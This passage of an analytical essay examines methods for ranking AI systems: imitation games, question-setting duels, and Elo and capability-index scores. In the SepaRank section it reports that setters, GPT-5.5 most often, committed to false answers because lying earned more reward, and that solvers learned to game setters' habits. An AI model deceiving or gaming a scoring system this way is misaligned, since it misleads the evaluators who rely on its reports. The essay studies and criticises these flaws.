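B does not always ask the questions it could. Only 62.6% of the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues analyzed contained at least one substantive question, such as a math problem or a request for an explanation. In some games the distinguisher gave its verdict in its first message, before the other agent had written anything, and the experimenters counted those verdicts too.

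Even good questions can also miss skills the imitator lacks if B asks only a few. Suppose B has 100 separate skills, tests four of them at random in each game and never misjudges an answer. An imitator that lacks five of the skills will not be tested on any of those five in 81% of its games. B's advantage is then about 0.09, so the imitator passes at a tolerance of 0.1.

If B is a weak judge, almost anyone can pass for it. Qwen3 32B judged Ministral 8B to be another Qwen in 24 of 25 games, more often than it accepted its own copies (23 of 25). The table gives the distinguishing advantages for this pair, calculated from the published counts, under the ordinary instructions and two stricter sets.

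| Imitator | Target and distinguisher | Ordinary instructions | Style and identity ruled out | Same, plus the hardest questions B can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Qwen3 32B | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ministral 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

At zero tolerance, Ministral ranks strictly above Qwen, a model four times its size, but the order reverses when the distinguishers have to ask hard questions. With 25 games of each kind, these small differences could be due to chance, and at a tolerance of 0.1 the two models tie throughout. Qwen ranks one place higher on both leaderboards that list them. The comparator mostly failed to find a difference between the models because neither was good at detecting one.

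A judge that doesn't know itself is no better, as GPT-5.4 showed by rejecting most of its own copies.

These failures are less surprising if questioning is harder than answering. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues considered the interrogator's role the most demanding in games of this kind, ahead of predicting and imitating. An agent may well be able to do things that it would never think to test for, or couldn't judge in another agent.

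Telling the distinguisher to ask hard questions helped Opus but not Gemini. With style and identity off limits, Opus caught the impostor in 7 of 25 games against Qwen and 1 against Gemini. When it was also told to ask the toughest questions whose answers it could check, those counts rose to 15 and 5. Gemini caught Qwen in all 25 games under the ordinary instructions, in 22 with style ruled out, and in only 15 when told to ask hard questions. Premise 2 would be reasonable for a distinguisher that knew the limits of its own abilities and set problems just inside them, but these results give no evidence that current models do this reliably.

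### Premise 3: producing B's behavior takes B's intelligence

Mitropolsky supports this premise by claiming that A's hardware must be at least as powerful as B's. By "powerful" he means what A can compute at all, however long it takes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly call the ability to imitate intelligent agents sufficient, but not necessary, for intelligence.

Successful imitation does not always show greater intelligence. A simple program with no intelligence of its own can imitate B perfectly by forwarding each question to a real B and sending back the reply. To prevent this, Mitropolsky and colleagues let the imitator interview a specimen of B only before the game.

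The philosopher Ned Block's machine works like a recording of that forwarding program. It stores every sensible conversation up to some length in an enormous table, and at each turn it looks up the conversation so far and sends the stored continuation. Oktar and colleagues compare its intelligence to a jukebox's. If it could pass for B, passing for B wouldn't require intelligence.

They also concede that such a machine may not be possible in practice, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the judge types 100 words over the whole conversation and has ten sensible choices for each. The table then needs 10^100 entries, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that passes must therefore work out most of its replies instead of storing them. It has to handle sentences nobody has written before, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence in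 conversation.

This answer depends on the judge being unpredictable. Chutchev showed that a judge with fixed rules can be fooled by a list of replies to a single conversation. Language models lie somewhere between that judge and an unpredictable one. If a distinguisher sends three messages and picks each from 1,000 common versions, a table of about a billion stored replies covers every possible game. At 1,000 characters per reply, the table fits on a one-terabyte disk. The table needn't be complete. If it covers nine games in ten and B always accepts its own copies, B's advantage is 0.05.

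A defender could say that the comparator ranks agents only by what they do, not how they do it. That is consistent, but then "at least as intelligent as B" means only that the table can produce B's replies in conversations that short. The table would fail at a fourth message. Premise 3 is the safest of the four when the questions are varied and the conversation is long, but it gets weaker as the questions become less varied or the conversation gets shorter.

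### Premise 4: a failed imitation reveals a missing ability

Mitropolsky considers A strictly more intelligent than B when A can do everything B can do and also has a way of telling itself apart from B. In that case B lacks something, but what it lacks may have little to do with intelligence, because some unintelligent machines are harder to imitate than many intelligent ones, as noted in the 2012 paper on Turing machines.

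Success at imitation may be a matter of style. Under the ordinary instructions, neither Gemini nor Opus could pass for the other. The published counts give a distinguishing advantage of 0.26 in both directions, so the two are incomparable at a tolerance of 0.1. With style and identity ruled out, the advantage against Gemini's imitation of Opus fell to 0.02, while the advantage against Opus's imitation of Gemini was still 0.16, which places Gemini strictly above Opus. Neither model's abilities had changed, and the imitators' instructions were the same as before. With 25 games of each kind, the 0.16 could have arisen by chance from a true value below 0.1, but the drop from 0.26 to 0.02 is too large to be chance, so Gemini had been failing to pass for Opus because of how it wrote.

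B may also fail at imitation because it lacks private information. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had people imitate a specific person instead of a person in general. A judge chats with a target and an impersonator, both of whom the judge knows, and has up to ten minutes to say which is the target. A question such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would identify the target immediately, so the rules set a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and disqualified players who asked unrelated personal questions. A wrong answer to the birthday question would not show that the impersonator was less intelligent than the target.

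The researchers also built a language-model system to impersonate one of the authors, using ten years of the author's messages. Judges picked the system over the author's friends in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing. If the system really was better than the friends at impersonating the author, its archive of messages is a more likely reason than greater intelligence.

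Finally, B may have had no exposure to A, which Mitropolsky and colleagues call "a deep problem". They don't discuss how this also favors newer models. Only the newer of two models can have trained on text about the other, so it could rank strictly above the older one without being more capable.

Letting the imitator interview its target first removes some of this ignorance, but it doesn't help every imitator. Ministral 8B fooled its targets in 38% of games without an interview and in 19% with one. A failure after a long interview is better evidence of a missing ability than a failure without one, because the imitator had a chance to learn. Imitation is arguably an ability too, since working out a stranger's habits from twenty questions takes skill, but an agent can lack that skill and still be better at everything else.

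### A dull program with a secret key

Premise 4 fails badly for the program described earlier, here called K, which sends a new random number each time and accepts only the code that its secret key produces from that number. Mitropolsky and colleagues leave "password attacks" of this more sophisticated kind to future work. No agent without the key can pass for K, even after an interview. If the key and the codes are 128 bits long, the chance of guessing a code is about 1 in 3 × 10^38, so K's advantage is effectively 0.5.

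K can't hold a conversation, so it is usually incomparable with agents that can. But this requires the other agent to recognize its own copies. At a tolerance of 0.1, every agent passes for GPT-5.4, including K, while GPT-5.4 can't pass for K. The definition would therefore make K, which is a few lines of code, strictly more intelligent than GPT-5.4.

A company could use the same trick on a good distinguisher. It could take any model M and make a second version, M*, that is identical except that it holds the key and uses it to check whoever it is questioning. M* can pass for M by answering as usual. M can't pass for M*, so M* is strictly above M, although it reasons, writes and calculates no better. Premises 1 to 3 aren't the problem here, because M* can do everything M can. The strict result shows that M lacks the 128-bit key that M* has.

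Using an outside judge without the key would remove the advantage, because the judge couldn't check the codes. M could answer each new number with a random code and repeat that code if the number came up again. This would fail if the judge had interviewed M* beforehand, because the judge could send a number from that interview and compare the replies.

### A system that cannot hide its skill

The test can also make the opposite error and miss a real superiority. Suppose system S does everything B does, equally well, and also speaks Finnish. S can't withhold this ability, so it always provides a Finnish translation when asked. B speaks no Finnish and knows it. In each game where S imitates B, B asks S and a copy of B for a sentence in Finnish. The copy says it can't write one, while S writes fluent Finnish and loses. B also loses when it has to imitate S. The test therefore treats the two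 as incomparable, although S can do everything B can and also speaks Finnish.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen says that the current models he tested could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A person had to write the persona for them.

An unwilling imitator fails the test just as an incapable one does. Opus stopped pretending to be Gemini when Gemini asked it directly. A model that always told the truth about its identity would fail to imitate any distinguisher that asked and recognized its own copies. However capable the honest model was, it could not rank above that distinguisher. Two versions of a model could therefore swap ranks because one had become more honest.

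So two agents can be "incomparable" even when one is better overall and the other is better at nothing. If S learned to hold back and then came out strictly above B, the result would show that S has a skill B lacks and can control when to use it. Only the skill matters for deciding which system can do more.

### Chatbots and people

GPT-4.5 passed the ordinary Turing Test in 2025, which meets half of the definition of "strictly more intelligent" than humans. The other half requires that people fail to imitate GPT-4.5, and there is some evidence on how well people pretend to be machines.

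It used to be easy for a person to pass as a chatbot. In 2015 a Motherboard journalist tried it on two acquaintances, chatting with each separately while also passing on the replies of a real chatbot, Mitsuku in one case and Rose in the other. Bruce Wilcox, one of Rose's makers, had said beforehand that "pretending to be a rubbish chatbot is not that hard". The journalist gave vague and irrelevant answers, and both acquaintances took the journalist for the bot and the bot for the person.

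Imitating a language model is harder. In one version of their live test, Zhang and colleagues told the human players to answer as a machine would, alongside GPT-3.5. The judges correctly identified both every time. Part of the failure was due to slow typing, because the players used phones and the researchers could not fully equalize response time and length. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found a similar gap in group chats, where people wrote 5.3 words per message on average and AI systems wrote more than three times as many. A person typing 40 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes for a 300-word reply that a chatbot finishes in seconds. An experimenter could hide this difference in speed by delaying every reply, but it would be much harder to hide that the person can't write 300 accurate words on Hungarian tax law, then on the chemistry of glazes, and then a sonnet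 in Portuguese.

But people were the judges in both of these trials, and the definition requires the judge to be a copy of the chatbot. Nobody seems to have run that version, and the chatbot might not be a good judge. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT finished conversations, with one labeled example to learn from, and it recognized 59% of the human speakers and 56% of the machines, an advantage of 0.075 over guessing. If copies of ChatGPT did no better in live games, people would pass for ChatGPT at a tolerance of 0.1 without trying to imitate it.

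GPT-5 is a better judge, as its scores on the short written answers show. But Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 tends to deny having written anything, so the wording of its task could decide the result. If it rejected its own copies as readily as it rejected people, its advantage would be close to zero and people would tie with it. If it were asked instead which of two players was the AI, it would probably catch the human players.

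With a competent judge, then, the definition would very likely have ranked some chatbots of 2025 strictly above humans. Premise 4 holds in this case, because a person who can't match a chatbot's speed and breadth lacks important abilities that the chatbot has.

The error in the verdict is in premise 2. The human judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly made small talk, so they tested very little of what people can do. They didn't find out whether GPT-4.5 could learn a job over several months, notice that a plan was failing and change it, or remember what someone had told it the week before. A strict result would show that the chatbot could pass for a person in a short typed chat and that people couldn't pass for the chatbot, but not that the chatbot could do everything a person can. To show that, the chatbot would have to pass even when judges spent weeks setting hard tasks and returning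 to earlier ones.

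## Contests in which AI systems set each other questions

A simpler way to compare two AI systems is to drop the imitation and let them test each other. System A outranks system B if A can set fair questions that B fails, while B can't do the same to A. A question is fair if it has a definite answer that can be worked out without information only the setter has. Writing style no longer matters, and neither system has to hide what it can do. Because no human has to write the questions, the contest isn't limited to human-level ability, as long as someone or something can mark the answers.

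Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy competed in this way. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a duel in 1535 in which Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each left thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to solve the other's. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems and Fior solved none of his, so Tartaglia was strictly above Fior by this definition. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) adds that Tartaglia had found a general solution to cubic equations before any method was public, so a single discovery may account for much of the difference in their scores.

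### Duels over puzzles that a computer can mark

The Token Games, which Henniger and Poesia introduced in February 2026, is a modern version of such a contest for language models. A puzzle is a short Python program that takes an input and returns True or False, and a solution is any input that makes it return True. For example, a program might return True only for a four-digit number whose square ends in the same four digits. The solution is 9376, whose square is 87,909,376. Finding this number takes some work, but checking it takes only one multiplication.

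Each round has up to four steps:

1. The setter reasons in private, then writes a puzzle and its own solution.
2. A computer runs the program on that solution. If the result isn't True, the opponent gets a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise the opponent sees the puzzle, but not the setter's solution or reasoning, and tries to solve it.
4. If the opponent fails, the setter gets a point. If the opponent succeeds, the round is a draw.

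A duel lasts 14 rounds. Each player spends seven in each role and can look back at earlier puzzles and results. Henniger and Poesia entered 18 models, counting two that also played at a lower reasoning effort, and ran 918 duels for about $2,400. They calculated Elo ratings from the results.

Models that were good at solving puzzles were usually good at setting them, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two success rates, but setting was much harder. The setter failed in 83.7% of rounds, either because its opponent solved the puzzle (55.6% of all rounds) or because its own solution was wrong (28.2%). Gemini 3 Flash got its own puzzle wrong just over half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 set easier puzzles, and its opponents solved 82% of them. Only GPT-5.4 won most of its rounds as setter.

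| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as setter | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 1746 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 1445 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 1000 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 9.5% | 739 | 14 |

In the last two rows, GPT-5.5 at low effort ranks three places below Haiku, although it was better at both solving and setting puzzles. It almost certainly gave away more points by setting puzzles that it couldn't solve itself, so the rating partly measures caution.

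The ratings correlate with five established benchmarks at between 0.69 and 0.84, but they order the top models differently. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on four of the five benchmarks. In the duels, GPT-5.4 is rated 300 points higher, which means it should take about 85% of the points against GPT-5.5, counting a draw as half a point. The gap is unlikely to be luck, because three separate runs of the tournament gave nearly the same ranking. The two models are almost equally good at solving questions, so most of the gap comes from setting them.

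### MathDuels

MathDuels, from April 2026, scores models separately on setting problems and on solving them. Each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. To make a problem, a model wrote instructions for creating a hard one, followed them, and then made the result harder.

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems, which the other models solved 62.9% of the time on average. The overall rating weights solving and writing problems equally. Based on the published ratings, GPT-5.4 would lead if solving counted for more than about 74% of the total. The two models' margins of error overlap, so first place is uncertain even with equal weights.

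Every solver was right on the same 39% of the valid problems, so those problems did not separate the models. Stronger setters were more useful. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems set by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those from the other setters. (Xu and colleagues count 275 problems by the two newest models, but 30 each would make 60, so the 275 presumably include problems from outside the main run.) If this pattern continues, the contest will get harder as the models improve, without people having to write new questions.

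The marking is weaker than in the Token Games, because the setter's answer to a mathematics problem may be wrong. When any solver disagreed with the setter, GPT-5.4, itself a contestant, read the problem and the competing solutions, threw out the problem if it had no single answer, and otherwise chose the correct one. It threw out 11 of the 570 problems. Xu and colleagues repeated the marking of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with GPT-5.4 on 97.5% of the decisions to keep or drop a problem and on 99.4% of the answers, so favoritism is not a serious worry here. A future contestant might pose a more serious problem if it found a correct solution that the marker couldn't follow. The marker could then choose the wrong answer, and the contest would again have a ceiling, this time at the marker's level.

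### Almost every model can stump another

Neither contest uses the strict definition, under which two models are incomparable if each sets even one valid puzzle that the other fails. Many pairs would then be incomparable. Even GPT-4o, the weakest entrant in the Token Games, won one of its 714 rounds as setter (0.1%), and GPT-5.4 failed about 1% of the valid puzzles it faced.

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes an earlier contest in which six models wrote short programs and predicted what one another's programs would output. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it always correctly answered one question that Sonnet always got wrong. Models also tended to write questions that suited them. When Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that the setter could answer itself, five setters remained, and four of them did better relative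 to their rivals on their own questions than on any other setter's.

Ratings avoid this by averaging results, so they again depend on how much weight each skill gets, and here the contestants set those weights through the puzzles they write. In Token Games, only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote puzzles about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation, and GPT-5.5 wrote all 28 puzzles about elliptic-curve cryptography. Adding or removing one contestant therefore changes which skills the others need. Gould and colleagues also point out that all the models might share a blind spot and write no puzzles that test it, in which case the contest would not reveal it.

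### Questions that only the setter can answer

A setter that asked "What number am I thinking of?" would beat every opponent, because it could reject any reply. If the setter has to write the number down first, it cannot change its answer, but the question is still unfair.

Factoring questions are harder to exclude. The setter picks two 300-digit prime numbers, multiplies them and asks for the factors of the product. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but nobody has a practical way to find the factors from the product alone. The setter has them only because it chose them, which gives it the same kind of advantage that the program with a secret key had in the imitation game.

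The rules of the Token Games allow such questions, since a setter only has to supply a working solution. Some of the puzzles involved factoring, and the strongest setters favored ciphers and hashing, a way of scrambling data that is hard to reverse. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography. These puzzles may still be fair, because a solver may spot a weakness in a badly designed cipher.

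Henniger and Poesia tested whether setters could solve their own puzzles without their notes. The opponent or the setter solved 95% of the valid puzzles, and Henniger and Poesia think the other 5% are probably just very hard. But opponents had already solved most of the valid puzzles during the duels. The published figures imply that, of the valid puzzles opponents failed to solve, setters also failed to solve about 22% when given them again. Setters may therefore have won roughly a fifth of their points by planting answers they could not have found themselves.

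The essay *Measuring ASI* suggests that an AI could show that it is far more intelligent than people by writing an exam that human experts can't pass but can easily mark once they see the answers. An addendum from February 2026 requires the AI to solve its own exam without the answer key. The author tried the idea on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and both wrote questions that relied on hidden information. Gemini asked people to guess one particular 20-word sentence. Opus asked them to find the rule behind a list of words, then discovered that its rule failed on the first word.

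The extra rule would exclude the large factoring problem, because a fresh copy of the setter couldn't solve it. But it would allow a question that depends on a secret key built into the model, since every copy would have the key.

Many questions have a fair answer that no program can check. In *LivingArena* (2026), ten models questioned one another over 3,600 rounds, and three other models did the judging. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead accepted an answer unless a rival pointed out a specific error in it. A judge can often check one alleged error in a long proof without understanding the rest. The model that set a question also had to defend its own answer in this way before other models had to attempt the question. In a trial with eight models, the ratings for answering correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics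 competitions.

Under either system, an error that nobody notices counts as a correct answer. Having the setter defend its answer also doesn't rule out factoring questions, because the setter's factors are correct.

### SepaRank pays setters for disagreement

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, tried to do without a judge. In their contest, SepaRank, the setter asks a question with two possible answers, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and commits to one of them before anyone replies. Several solvers then each state a probability that the committed answer is 1. The setter's reward is four times the variance of those probabilities:

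reward = (4/m) × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where m is the number of solvers, pᵢ is the probability that solver i states and p̄ is their average. The reward is 0 if all the solvers state the same probability, and 1 if half of them state 0 and the other half state 1. A setter gains nothing from a question that defeats everybody equally.

Each solver's loss is its Brier score, (p − y)², where p is its stated probability of yes and y is the committed answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). A solver minimizes its expected loss by stating the probability it actually assigns. For example, if it assigns a 70% probability to yes, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30 and stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

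The table works through three invented questions for five solvers, each with "yes" as the committed answer.

| Question | Stated probabilities | Setter's reward | Solvers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 each |
| Hard | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.25, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Private | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 each |

A private question should earn the setter no reward, because no solver has any reason to favor either answer. The same is true of a yes-or-no factoring question, such as whether the middle digit of the smaller factor is odd. To earn a reward, a setter has to find a question that some solvers can work out and others can't.

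This argument assumes that solvers are not overconfident when they can't answer a question. In the trial, GPT-4o mini was often confidently wrong, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 0.5. If one such solver states 0.9 in reply to a private question and the other four state 0.5, the setter earns a small reward of 0.10 from that solver's overconfidence, without having shown any ability.

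The reward also doesn't depend on which solvers are right. The setter of the hard question above would earn the same 0.51 even if the two solvers who were nearly certain of the right answer were the weakest of the five.

### The least honest setter came first

Han and colleagues tested SepaRank on 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds each, with five solvers per question. In one version, the setter wrote a program that returned 1 or 0, and in the other it asked a question in ordinary language. A model's total score gave equal weight to setting and solving. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. The total scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on other benchmarks. As with the nine models in the imitation experiment, the result is not very impressive, because almost any sensible test would put GPT-4o mini far below GPT-5.5.

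A serious flaw in the rules let setters commit to answers they knew were false. The solvers' losses depended on the committed answer even when the program returned something else. In the program version, 87% of commitments were true, but the false ones earned setters 2.4 times as much. Lying probably earns more because it splits the solvers between those who answer with what the program returns and those who suspect a lie and give the false answer. GPT-5.5, which came first, was also the least honest setter. Han and colleagues found that it committed to a false answer 41% of the time, sometimes reusing a puzzle with a true commitment in one game and a false one in another.

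The flaw also distorts the solvers' scores. Suppose a program returns 1 but the setter has committed to 0. A solver that reads the program correctly and gives 1 a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.90, while one that predicts a false commitment and gives 1 a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

In a further run, where the models had room to reason and could see who had set each question, some learned to base their answers on the setter's past behaviour instead of the question itself. After one setter asked "Does 2 + 2 equal 4?" and committed to "no" as the answer, Qwen 3.7-Max responded to that setter's later questions by stating a probability of 0.5. Kimi K2.7 noticed that another setter always committed to "yes" on questions about the current year, so it stated a probability of 1.0 on those questions regardless of the true year.

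The setters also learned from one another, since they could all see which questions had succeeded. In the ordinary-language version, Han and colleagues found that duplicates rose from 3% of the questions in the first quarter of a game to 20% in the last.

### Intelligence, or skill at reading rivals?

Han and colleagues argue that separating a group of rivals requires understanding their abilities and intentions, so this skill should go together with general intelligence. This is plausible, since poker players need a similar skill and few people would say it is unrelated to intelligence. Lying would also stop helping the setters if most solvers came to expect lies and stated 0.5, but the setters' honesty did not change over the course of the games.

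The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is hard to reconcile with this defense. It had the third-lowest loss as a solver in the program version but came only fifth overall. Its commitments were true 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained what the program would do. Solvers therefore tended to agree, and Opus earned almost nothing as a setter. If its developer trained it to lie and to leave out the comments, its rank would probably rise, even though it would be no better as a solver. An honest model is at a similar disadvantage in the imitation game.

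For programs, the organizers can easily stop a setter from gaining by a false commitment. They run each program and score the solvers against its real output. Private questions still earn the setter close to nothing if the solvers are well calibrated. This remedy doesn't work for open-ended questions, because nobody can establish that a commitment was false without judging the question.

Interpreting the scores for setting and answering questions separately would also help. Marro and colleagues warn that a model that writes harder questions is not necessarily better overall, and that its setting score can depend on how the organizers word the instructions. They consider success at answering hard questions clearer evidence of capability. The Token Games and MathDuels support this caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best setter of mathematics problems but only third at setting program puzzles,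 whereas GPT-5.4 was the best solver in both. A contest can still use hard questions written by the models without counting question-setting toward their rank.

None of these contests had human contestants, so they don't directly show whether any model is above human level. A team of mathematicians could enter the Token Games under the existing rules, though the organizers would have to decide how long the team gets for each puzzle. If a model solved every puzzle the team set and the team solved none of the model's, the result would show that the model was ahead, but not by how much.

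## Ability scores estimated from results on many tests

Most published rankings of AI systems are based on a large number of votes between pairs of answers or scores on fixed tests, rather than on imitation games or duels. The people who compile these rankings calculate the one number per system that best fits the results.

### Ratings from pairwise votes

On a preference leaderboard, people compare two systems' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). An Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 log₁₀ s, so that

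P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. Unlike a Turing Score, which averages an agent's results, a Bradley-Terry rating takes into account how strong the agent's opponents were.

EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a typical gap between two systems on a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204. On the standard Elo scale, a 67-point lead means Fable should win about 60% of their comparisons. Each rating has a 95% margin of error of 25 to 30 points, so if the errors are independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 65%.

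Different kinds of superiority can produce the same 60% win rate, and so the same gap of about 70 points. Fable might be slightly better at every task, or it might win every time on one-fifth of the tasks and only match the other system on the rest, where votes split evenly.

Votes also split evenly when voters can't tell which answer is better. People can judge whether a scene looks right, but few will look up whether a court case cited in a legal answer exists. Like the human judges discussed earlier, voters who can't check an answer judge it by its style. A large difference in ability can therefore produce a small gap in ratings, or a gap in the wrong direction.

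The model also assumes that winning is transitive. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. No set of ratings can describe a cycle like the one between KataGo, its adversary and the amateurs. If three players each always beat the next one around the circle, the best-fitting ratings are equal, so the model gives each player a 50% chance in every game even though the winner is certain.

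### Questions as opponents

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, extends the idea to tests with right answers. Each system has a latent ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a, the question's slope, measures how sharply it separates abilities just above b from those just below. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If it is one unit above and the slope is 1, its chance is 73%.

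This is Elo's formula with the question as the opponent. It can compare systems that never answered the same questions, as long as other systems link the two sets of questions. Because every useful question has a positive slope, the formula also assumes that the system with the higher ability has a better chance of answering every question correctly. This is a strong assumption, since it rules out two systems that are each better at different questions.

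### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Benchmarks for language models wear out quickly, so models released three years apart have often taken no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined old and new benchmarks on one scale by treating a whole benchmark as if it were a single question. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

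where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope.

An invented example with slopes of 1 shows how benchmarks are joined. An old model scores 50% on an old benchmark of difficulty 0, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts it at 2. It scores 50% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. A recent model scores 88% on the new benchmark, which puts it at 4. The recent model is four units above the old one, though no benchmark was given to both. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

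The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives figures for the models just before them:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
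|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall score than Fable 5.1, but if Fable's lead in software is real, neither model matches or beats the other on every task. Small gaps in the overall score should also be interpreted cautiously. The 90% interval for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, is about three points wide. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

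Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures a model's capabilities, but they assume one does for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation between models. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

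The index is also an average whose weights depend on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions. Epoch AI warns that specialized models may receive low scores and that developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work on tasks outside it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly the same score on the index.

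### Is there one general factor?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was the reason. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Developers and testers had published only 42% of the possible scores.

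Models that score well on one benchmark strongly tend to score well on others. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. Krakauer then calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted total that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, it captured 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% typically on human tests.

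Part of that figure reflects when the models were released. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together even if the benchmarks measure unrelated skills. Krakauer therefore removed the trend over time and also looked at models released close together.

| Models | Number of models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one number |
|---|---|---|---|
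| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The 77% that remains after the correction is good evidence of a general factor. Krakauer compared the results with 10,000 random shufflings of the scores. In every group big enough to test, the first component was far larger than chance would produce.

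The "fall" is much less certain. Krakauer attributes it to specialization, as developers adopted different designs and trained some models to reason at length. But the 64% comes from four models on four benchmarks, where random scores would give a first component of about 60% on average, so it is weak evidence of anything. The shuffling test found no significant second factor in any group, and Krakauer calls the second dimension only suggestive. The drop from 92% to 77% compares seven models with seven others. It could also happen without specialization, because when models are closer in overall ability, more of the variation in their scores comes from noise and individual quirks.

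Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations turned negative after subtracting the general factor, and interprets this as a trade-off in which gains in one skill weaken another. Most of that effect follows from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

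A general factor doesn't have to reflect a single mechanism. Models' scores could rise and fall together just because the models were trained on overlapping text. The cause matters little for ranking as long as the pattern holds. A single score will usually rank two models correctly if they are far apart, but will often fail if they are close. The pattern was also found only among language models, so it may not hold for other AI systems or for humans.

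### Placing people on the scale

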